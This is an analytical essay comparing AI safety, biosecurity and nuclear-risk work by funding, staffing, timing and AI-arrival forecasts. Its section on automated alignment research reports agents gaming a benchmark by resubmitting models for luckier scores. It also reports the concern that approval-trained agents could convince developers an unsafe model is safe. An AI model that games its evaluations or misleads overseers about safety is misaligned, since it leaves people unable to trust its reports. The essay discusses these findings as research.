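Counting second-hand effort at full value also overstates r, which includes only relevant effort. A biosecurity grantmaker complained in May 2026 that public health experts mostly treat engineered pathogens as outside their job, while many biodefence experts are reluctant to study weapons whose effects would spread far beyond a battlefield. If only 1% of a $10 billion pandemic budget (an invented figure) bears on extinction, the budget counts as $100 million. Whether biology is crowded depends heavily on that percentage, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

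### Money and people in 2025 and 2026

AI safety has grown well beyond the four employees it once had in California. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from a total of about 400 in 2022. The estimate is based on a list of organisations and guesses at how many staff at each work on safety. One reader pointed out that counting only employees of AI safety organisations misses many academics and Chinese groups. Another said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed for his own centre work on anything specific to advanced AI. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, so the true number is likely to be higher.

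Funding has grown faster. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, lists what the main grantmakers gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The amounts add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, which grew out of GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project, accounts for $400 million of the first total and an expected $1 billion of the second. Many of the figures are guesses. Coefficient's 2026 forecast is about as much as it gave to all its causes in 2025, and the forecast for Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, doubles its figure for the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The totals leave out safety spending by AI companies and governments, and they include the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, part of which is biosecurity.

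The grantmaker who complained about public health experts also counted about 160 people worldwide whose full-time job is reducing existential risk from biology. The count excludes anyone who does this work only part time. Only about ten people work full time on mirror bacteria. These bacteria don't exist yet, but they would be built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules and might evade many of the body's defences.

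Nuclear risk is the field where private funding has shrunk. Foundations gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security between 2014 and 2020, and the MacArthur Foundation supplied roughly half of the field's private money before it left. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) describes Carnegie as the largest remaining private funder and says that support for research and training new experts has dwindled. Carnegie and four other funders pledged up to $10.2 million to a joint fund. Its first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that 12 of them received a total of $5.44 million.

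Most spending on nuclear risk comes from governments, so the field may be less neglected than that suggests. One commenter on the EA Forum guessed that the total was around $4 billion a year. If so, losing every foundation would reduce it by little more than 1%. If all that government money is relevant, the next private dollar is worth hardly more than before. But if foundations pay for things governments won't, such as outside criticism of nuclear strategy, the next private dollar may be worth about twice as much as it was before half the private money went away.

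So AI safety is no longer the most neglected of the three. It has about seven times as many people as biosecurity aimed at preventing extinction, though the AI count is looser. If everything else in Cotton-Barratt's formula were equal, AI would have to be more than seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics for the next researcher to do more good there. Ord puts the ratio at only three, so on his figures she would do about 2.3 times as much good in biosecurity. The superforecasters thought AI 38 times as likely to cause extinction as an engineered pathogen, which favours AI by a factor of about 5.5. Their figures make the stronger case for working on AI, even though they were the least worried about it, because they were even less worried about pathogens.

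These calculations are rough because they use current staff numbers in place of future effort, leave out indirect work on pandemics, and use estimates of the risk that remains after people have tried to reduce it. Counting indirect work or replacing Ord's 10% with the risk before any safety work would strengthen the case for AI. Growth in AI funding weakens it, since tripling the eventual total cuts the value of the next dollar to a third.

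### How much the whole world should spend

A field can be better staffed than its neighbours and still be much too small. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to work out the right size for AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

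In his model, a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as x rises, and the person survives to enjoy a future worth V. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, with c + x = y,

where u is the satisfaction she gets from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would have done as consumption. Jones assumes that

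δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, N is the number of people paying, and α measures how well the money works. His baseline is a 1% risk arriving in ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Future generations count for nothing.

With these numbers, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty. Jones also ran the model ten million times with parameters drawn at random, including risks between zero and 2%. The average optimal share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, generally because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

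The baseline calculation seems wrong, at least in the March 2025 version. Consumption is about $56,000 per person per year, so giving up 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. Cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error appears to be a mismatch of units, because the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. With this corrected, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so a purely selfish population should spend nothing. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP would be the right amount for a risk of 10%.

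Jones's general conclusion may well still hold. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and giving any weight to future generations raises the answer a lot. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, more than 150 times what the grantmakers expect to give in 2026. But the figure for how much spending reduces the risk is an assumption, and an organisation choosing between AI and pandemics would need a separate figure for each.

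Jones's curve also undermines the argument that the next dollar for AI safety is especially valuable because the field is small. In his model, spending 1% of a year's GDP reduces the value of the next dollar by less than 1%, so that value hardly depends on how much others have given. With logarithmic returns, raising spending from $2 billion to $290 billion would reduce it by more than 99%. Anyone who cites Jones to show that AI safety needs far more money, and also argues from the field's small size, needs to explain why both curves are right.

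### Work that does harm

These formulas all assume that extra work helps at least a little, but Wei Dai argued that work on AI might not. In the comments on his 2012 post, he wrote that any progress is bad if it brings forward the date by which humanity must solve the problem without contributing to the solution, even if it poses no immediate danger. One commenter gave the example of a program that proves theorems and has no goals involving the outside world. Wei Dai asked what would happen if someone used its design to build a system that did act in the world.

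The same worry applies to Friendly AI research, since a theory of how to build a mind with stable goals may also help people who don't care which goals it has. Wei Dai suggested that it might be better not to do the research for this reason. Vladimir Nesov replied that the research could well make an unsafe AI more likely within any given number of years, but that it also made humanity more likely to solve the problem eventually. He recalled putting the chance of never solving it at 95% if people did the research before brain emulation arrived, and 97% if they didn't.

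Nesov is right that an earlier date isn't the only thing that matters. But his case rests on a two-point difference between two guesses, which a modest increase in the danger elsewhere would cancel. If a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of risk, as McAleese guessed, a project that directly removes 0.01 points but brings advanced AI forward by more than about four days does more harm than good. A small group working on theory probably doesn't move the date that much, but research that improves a popular product might, which was Nielsen's complaint about training chatbots on human feedback.

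People were still arguing about this more recently on LessWrong, under a post by Wei Dai on the early years of AI safety. One commenter thought that the Institute, by then called MIRI, had made matters worse, as much by its attitude as by its results. It kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build a superintelligence, and the commenter wished it had worked more on governance. Another commenter defended trying to solve alignment as fast as possible, which is different from trying to finish before a rival. This commenter argued that even excellent governance only provides more time, and that the solution must eventually come from technical research. They still wanted to fund both, because each has diminishing returns.

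Other fields have the same problem. The biosecurity grantmaker would like people to show officials how AI could help someone design a pathogen, but only if they are careful about what else people could learn from the demonstrations. It also warns that attempts to influence policy can backfire. An organisation comparing AI with pandemics should therefore subtract the likely harm from the benefits of work on each. For AI, most of that harm comes from bringing the deadline closer, which does the most damage if alignment researchers are making good progress and would have used the lost time well.

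## Which work can pay off before the deadline

However good a project is, it can't help with a danger that arrives before the project is finished. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, but assuming a date makes it easier to see which work could help in time. Thirty years is long enough for nearly any project an organisation might start today, but many would take longer than three to five years.

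### Ord's five effects

Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* describes five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another.

Nearsightedness is the only one of these considerations that favours waiting. People understand distant dangers poorly, so they often prepare for them in the wrong way. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have done more good, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the work anyway.

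Course setting means finding out whether the present direction is wrong and, if so, changing it. The earlier this happens, the more it is worth. For example, according to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders of the Singularity Institute set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the Institute turned to alignment around 2003. If he had noticed ten years later, the Institute would have spent those years making the problem worse.

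Self-improvement is also better started early, since a student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. Ord counts better time management, political influence, and anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement, as long as the gain lasts and takes little to keep up.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour much faster, and Ord thinks one early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth levels off once the people most likely to be interested have joined, and a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.

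Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so even a large crew needs to begin early. Ord was least certain about this effect. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

In 2014, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers among them said 2050. Ord therefore planned for its arrival in 25 to 35 years. He thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done now instead of later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are right, an hour of work on growth in 2014 was worth over a hundred hours of direct research. He advised putting more of the next decade's effort into course setting, self-improvement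 and growth, and leaving more of the specialist research until afterwards. He made exceptions for early studies that show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, or keep donors and recruits interested.

Twelve years later, an editor at the EA Forum brought back the copy that the Global Priorities Project had supplied, and asked whether people should have spent more of the decade building money, power and community. One commenter thought the movement still had less talent and power than it needed for the big problems, and that it had several times taken resources away from efforts that were growing well.

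### The same effects with a few years left

A hundredfold return over thirty years is growth of about 17% a year. At that rate, an hour of recruiting becomes 2.2 hours of work after five years and 1.6 hours after three. If recruits need two years of training first, these figures fall to 1.6 and 1.2. The extra hours also come at the very end, too late to complete a project that takes a year. Investment does worse than recruiting, because money growing at 3% a year buys only 16% more labour after five years.

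A three-year degree takes up a tenth of a thirty-year career, so it recovers the lost time if it makes the graduate 11% more productive. If only five years remain when she starts, she has two left to use it, and it has to make her two and a half times as productive.

Course setting loses less of its value when time is short. Six months of studying which problem to work on takes up a tenth of a five-year programme, and is worthwhile if it makes the remaining work more than 11% more valuable. A researcher who discovers she has been working on the wrong risk could easily gain that much, but the study has to end early enough for her to act on it.

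Nearsightedness also becomes less of a problem. If advanced AI is five years away, it will probably be developed from systems that researchers can already examine. If direct research therefore no longer loses nine-tenths of its value by being early, the hundredfold advantage of recruiting shrinks to about twofold. It shrinks further, to almost nothing, if the deadline is three years away and recruits need training.

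So when time is short, Ord's reasoning leads to nearly the opposite advice. An organisation should check its direction quickly and then put most of its effort into direct work. Ord expected something like this, since he wrote that the best career advice might move towards specialist technical work over the decades. He wanted people to gather money and influence early because they suit almost any plan, but they do no good if they are still unused when AI arrives.

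### Theory that cannot be hurried

Direct work only helps if it can be finished, and serial depth may make that impossible for Friendly AI. Suppose a project contains S years of steps that have to follow one another, plus W researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves. With n researchers, it takes about

S + W/n years.

The table compares two invented projects, each with 200 researcher-years of divisible work. One is a theory that requires a twenty-year sequence of steps, and the other is a study of existing models that requires a one-year sequence.

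| Researchers | Theory | Work on existing models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 years | 11 years |
| 50 | 24 years | 5 years |
| 100 | 22 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 20.2 years | 1.2 years |

With a five-year deadline, hiring more people can help finish a project in time if its parts can be done simultaneously, but not if it is a chain of steps that must be done in order and will take longer than five years. Theoretical work can form such a chain if each idea depends on the one before. For example, nobody can prove that an AI will keep its goals while rewriting itself until somebody has worked out what it means, mathematically, for such a system to have a goal. Testing existing models can be sped up by hiring, because a hundred people can look for a hundred different flaws at once.

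*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives serial depth, the amount of work that must be done one step after another, as the most likely reason for humanity not to get Friendly AI. Yudkowsky expected Friendly AI to need more mathematics and insight, whereas people could build an unfriendly one by combining many separate pieces and using more computing power. Extra people and money would therefore help the unfriendly project more. He concluded that slower economic growth might be good news, and said he would prefer the deadline to fall in 2055 instead of 2035.

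In an example Wei Dai gave in the comments, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and people now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. If the economy never grows, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Either way, people have done 100 units of work on Friendly AI by then, because the ratio between the two never changes. But growth leaves them about 65 fewer years in which to do that work in sequence. Wei Dai's own worry was that it also leaves less time for something to change the situation.

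Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument depends on a long list of claims that are unlikely to all be true, including that AI will come quite soon and that a theory of stable goals will determine whether it is friendly. The first claim looks much stronger now than it did in 2013. The second is still in dispute, and it matters a great deal for a small organisation. If methods developed on today's models can make advanced AI safe, there is time to do useful work, but if safety requires the theory, finishing other research on schedule won't help.

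In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". By 2024, MIRI thought the whole alignment field very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In a late 2023 poll answered by most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AI would reach a human level of generality in nine years. MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research and to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This makes sense if the main obstacle is that research steps must be done in sequence, since hiring more people would not then speed up the work enough. If a theory needs twenty years and AI is nine years away, an eleven-year halt would provide the missing time.

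One MIRI staff member disagreed. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also doubted that efforts to regulate AI would have substantial success within one to three years. If she was right, policy work also takes a long time to pay off, and an organisation that expects AI in three years can't rely on it.

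A commenter on the update argued that MIRI was giving up too soon, because conceptual progress can be sudden. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them had similar assumptions. On this view, more people could help by trying independent approaches rather than dividing up the same chain of steps. If each independent approach has a 2% chance of leading to a solution within five years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten approaches and 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and people who learned the subject from the same few texts are not independent. But the calculation gives an organisation with a short deadline some reason to fund unusual approaches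 before adding another person to an old one.

### Lead times for the other risks

A short deadline affects work on state risks more gradually. If advanced AI is T years away and a project takes L years to have an effect, the project can reduce the danger for the remaining T − L years. If the hazard is constant, the project can affect a fraction (T − L)/T of the danger that comes before advanced AI.

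| Lead time | AI in 3 years | AI in 5 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 83% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 years | 33% | 60% | 93% |
| 4 years | none | 20% | 87% |
| 10 years | none | none | 67% |

An alignment method does all of its good if developers have it when they build advanced AI, but it may do none if it arrives a month later, so its value doesn't decline gradually with delay.

The table understates the value of slower projects if AI makes the other risks grow. If the hazard doubles every year for five years, the last three years contain 90% of the danger, compared with 60% if the hazard is constant, so a project that takes two years to start working misses only 10% of it. The table also omits any benefits after AI arrives, which could be considerable for work against nuclear war.

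Protective equipment is among the quicker defences, because people already know how to make it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers in the United States. The national stockpile had about 540 million disposable masks in 2022, which would barely last them ten days. Factories need time to increase production. The Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic* warns that early demand would probably exceed the stockpile and the extra production combined, so governments need to buy equipment beforehand.

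Reusable respirators would last longer. In a report for the American government, the Center for Health Security (2024) at Johns Hopkins University recommended a first purchase of 200,000 for about $10 million, or $50 each. That would be enough for 0.4% of the essential workers. Supplying all of them at the same price would cost $2.5 billion. A willing government could probably place the first order within months, but the full number might require new factories.

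Those factories may not stay open. American mask makers had a flood of orders in January 2021, but the orders disappeared once cheap Chinese masks returned. According to IndustryWeek's *There Are Better Ways to Build a Domestic PPE Supply Chain*, up to 10 of the 29 domestic manufacturers had stopped production by that September. The article suggests that the government pay firms to keep spare capacity for emergencies. A stockpile is safer than a factory for someone planning five years ahead, because it doesn't depend on further orders, but the factory looks better over thirty years, because masks wear out in storage.

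Work on early detection of pathogens could pay off quickly or slowly, depending on what already exists. A laboratory that samples sewage can add a test for another virus fairly easily, but a country without such laboratories has to fund, build and staff them first. Work on producing food after a nuclear war has darkened the sky could also be quick or slow. In five years, an organisation might finish a plan for converting existing factories, and perhaps test it on a small scale, but it is unlikely to create a new industry.

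Arms agreements vary most in how long they take. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took effect about two months after it was signed, while the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and did not take effect until 1997. Both also took years to negotiate. A campaign for a new treaty is therefore a poor choice for an organisation that expects AI in three years, unless governments are already close to agreement. A hotline between two governments, or a change to one country's procedures for handling false alarms, requires far fewer governments to agree.

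Short timelines favour work that pays off quickly, whether or not it concerns AI. Within AI, they favour training beginners to test models over constructing a theory from nothing. Elsewhere, they favour buying respirators over negotiating a treaty. An organisation that moved a biosecurity specialist from stockpiles to the mathematics of stable goals because AI was coming soon would be moving them to work that takes longer to pay off.

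### Whether AI will do the safety research itself

Lead times would change if AI could do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. They gave each fault to a team of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them and shared the results. Each trial used about half an hour of training on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

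The agents reduced all ten faults, and Anthropic reports that they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The chosen methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method for comparison. On all seven of the faults the people covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labour in which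 people choose what to measure, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some safety training, and the test covered only the same ten faults.

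The best argument for delaying object-level work (direct research on the risk itself) is that agents cost much less than people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, an organisation that saves $150,000 can later buy 37,500 hours from agents instead of 1,000 from people, and future agents will probably be better. Waiting also reduces nearsightedness, since researchers will know more about the systems they have to make safe. An organisation that pays people today to search for ways to make a chatbot less sycophantic is paying for work that agents already do cheaply.

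However, the agents needed tests that somebody else had written. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no measure to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may only appear when an AI works alone for days, so each experiment would be slow however little the researcher cost. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI's abilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about economic growth in 2013. Cheap AI labour can also be used to make AI more powerful, and that work may be easier to divide among many agents.

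People also have to know whether the research is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could persuade developers that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing it is trying to deceive them. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people often misjudge it. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment developers might discover them only after releasing the dangerous AI.

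Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about combining evidence from agents that share the same training. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but still 1 in 10 if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. That rate is reassuring about research with fixed tests and a separate program checking the code, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that must judge whether the combined evidence is good enough.

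Automation might still allow work with great serial depth to be finished in time, since AI can think faster than people. If AI researchers work k times as fast as humans and are available for w years before advanced AI arrives, they can complete work that would take humans S years in sequence only if kw is at least S. If a theory would take humans twenty years and the AI researchers had one year, they would have to work twenty times as fast. Five years of human progress beforehand would lower this to fifteen times. So early theoretical work keeps some value under a short deadline, provided that researchers write it up clearly enough for others to continue and that AI can be trusted to continue it.

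Waiting also wastes staff time, which the comparison of hourly wages leaves out. An organisation can save money for three years, but not the working hours of the staff it already has. Those people should work on what the agents will need first. They can write tests for failures that nobody measures yet, find ways to check research that is hard to judge, and look for evidence that the first generation of AI researchers is trustworthy. This work must be finished before developers hand research over to the agents, which will probably happen some time before advanced AI arrives, so its deadline is earlier than T.

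## Dividing effort when the arrival date is uncertain

Assuming an arrival date for advanced AI makes it easy to see which projects could finish in time, but an organisation has to choose without knowing the date. Planning for the median, the year by which advanced AI is as likely as not to have arrived, can lead to the wrong choice even if the median is correct.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI soon. In early 2026, his median forecast for AI as good as top human experts at nearly all intellectual work was 2030. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that this AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later.

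Suppose an organisation can fund either a small project that will be ready in January 2029 or a large one that will be ready in January 2033 and do three times as much good. Either project is useless if AI arrives before it is ready. There is a 72% chance that AI won't have arrived by January 2029, and a 37% chance that it won't have arrived by January 2033. If the small project's benefit counts as 1, its expected value is 0.72 and the large project's is 3 × 0.37 = 1.11. The large project therefore has the higher expected value, although someone who assumed AI would arrive in 2030 would choose the small one because the large one would come too late.

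The right method is to work out how much good a project does for each possible arrival date and take the average,

V = Σ p(t) × v(t),

where p(t) is the chance that AI arrives in year t, and v(t) is the good the project does if AI arrives then.

Planning for the median also understates the danger from other risks. Ord's median is 2038, about 12 years away, but his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. A rough summary is a 30% chance of 3 years, a 40% chance of 12 and a 30% chance of 100. The average wait is then about 36 years, three times the median. At the constant hazard of 0.077% a year from *The Precipice*, the other risks add up to 0.9% over 12 years but average 2.7% across the three dates, mostly because of the 100-year wait. An organisation that plans for 2038 would therefore undervalue work on pandemics and nuclear war, and would also be unprepared for AI in 2029.

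### Early and late AI

The arrival date also determines how much work other people will have time to do on the problem. Cotton-Barratt used his two 2015 models to compare work that helps if AI arrives within 20 years with work that helps if it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He left out the possibility that it takes longer.

His first model estimates the value of work on early AI relative to work on late AI by multiplying three ratios: the chance of early AI divided by the chance of late AI, the relevance of present work to early AI divided by its relevance to late AI, and the total work that late AI will have received divided by the total for early AI. The second model multiplies the same ratio of chances by the work already done on late AI divided by the work already done on early AI. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

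| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI to chance of late AI | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work does about three times as much good on early AI as on late AI, even though the median researcher thought early arrival much less likely. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so the extra unit does about one and a half times as much good on late AI.

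The models give different results because a new researcher's work attracts nobody else in the first but brings in more people in the second. In the first model, if AI arrives late, other people have decades to contribute, so her year is a tenth as large a share of the total work as it would be if AI arrived early, and it is worth a tenth as much. In the second, making a field 1% larger does equal good for either arrival date. Early AI's only remaining advantage is that people had done a third as much work on it, so her year was a larger percentage increase.

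Cotton-Barratt thought both models were unrealistic and expected the truth to lie between them. The second favours late AI because it assumes that a field keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives, whereas real fields level off.

The estimates are weak evidence. The researchers all worked at one institute, and they discussed the chance of early AI before giving their numbers. They did not discuss the other ratios beforehand, but there were only five estimates of each. In the first model, using the lowest estimate in every row would give 0.12, and using the highest would give 153. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that replacing one person's numbers with another's could reverse the answer. He concluded only that early AI perhaps deserved more attention than it was getting, and that the two kinds of work were of roughly similar value, so an unusually good project for one date would often beat an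 ordinary one for the other.

A reader of the forum post *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time* asked its author what work on early AI would look like. He suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values. He admitted all of this could prove useless.

Early AI looks much more likely now than it did to those researchers. If, for example, it is three times as likely as late AI and the other medians are unchanged, the first model gives 3 × 1.5 × 10 = 45 and the second gives 3 × 3 = 9, so both favour early AI. With those medians, the second model favours early AI whenever the ratio of early to late chances is above one third, which means a more than 25% chance of early arrival if AI comes within 70 years.

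The other medians are out of date too. AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, and many of them study existing models, so early AI will get far more work than seemed likely in 2015. People may already have done more work on early AI than on late AI. If the ratio of past work on late AI to that on early AI has fallen from 3 to 0.5, and late AI will receive three times as much total work as early AI instead of ten times, the results drop from 45 to 13.5 and from 9 to 1.5. Present work may also have become more relevant to early AI.

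A 20-year dividing line is also less useful when people disagree about whether AI will arrive in three years or fifteen. Ord gives AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so arrival in that time is a quarter as likely as arrival afterwards. With the 2015 medians, the first model then gives 3.75 and the second gives 0.75, almost the same disagreement as before. Someone who puts the chance at one half gets 15 and 3.

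### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI are hard to compare because they are often about different events. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026 the group gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier that August.

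The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is much harder to achieve. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a comparison of forecasts by Lee (2026), it has to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person costs. The experts' median arrival date is 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, and Lee wonders how anybody will score that prediction. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of October 2032 for what it calls the first general AI system. Ord wants to know the deadline for alignment, so he forecasts AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned.

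| Forecast | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | – | October 2032 | – |
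| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | – | 2050 | – |

Lifland's median is only about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but his 90% date is forty years later. So two people in the same group can nearly agree on the median and still have good reason to plan differently.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast again in November, mainly because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

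Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. By this they mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

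This is serious evidence, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published report, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore any further speedup from automation, put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

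In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to reach a very different conclusion. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts imply. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published the same detail. He and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if models are improving faster on benchmarks than at ordinary work. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a little below even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

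People who run AI companies have also become more confident that AGI will arrive soon. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. His co-founder Shane Legg raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Hassabis acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously, which is a reason to discount that language somewhat.

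Company leaders have a better recent forecasting record than one might expect. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had been the most pessimistic, experts less so, and company leaders slightly too optimistic. This makes the 2050 median look late. But a group that forecasts 18 months of progress well could still be wrong about the last steps to AGI.

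### Ord's case for a later date

Ord defended longer timelines in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, though his median was still 2038. He doubts that AI improving itself will set off an intelligence explosion. If progress mostly needs many small adjustments, current models may be able to make them. But it may instead need rare new ideas, such as the original idea of neural networks, and Ord does not think AI has shown it can produce those. Mathematicians have used AI to prove hard statements, but he considers inventing a new branch of mathematics a different and more impressive ability.

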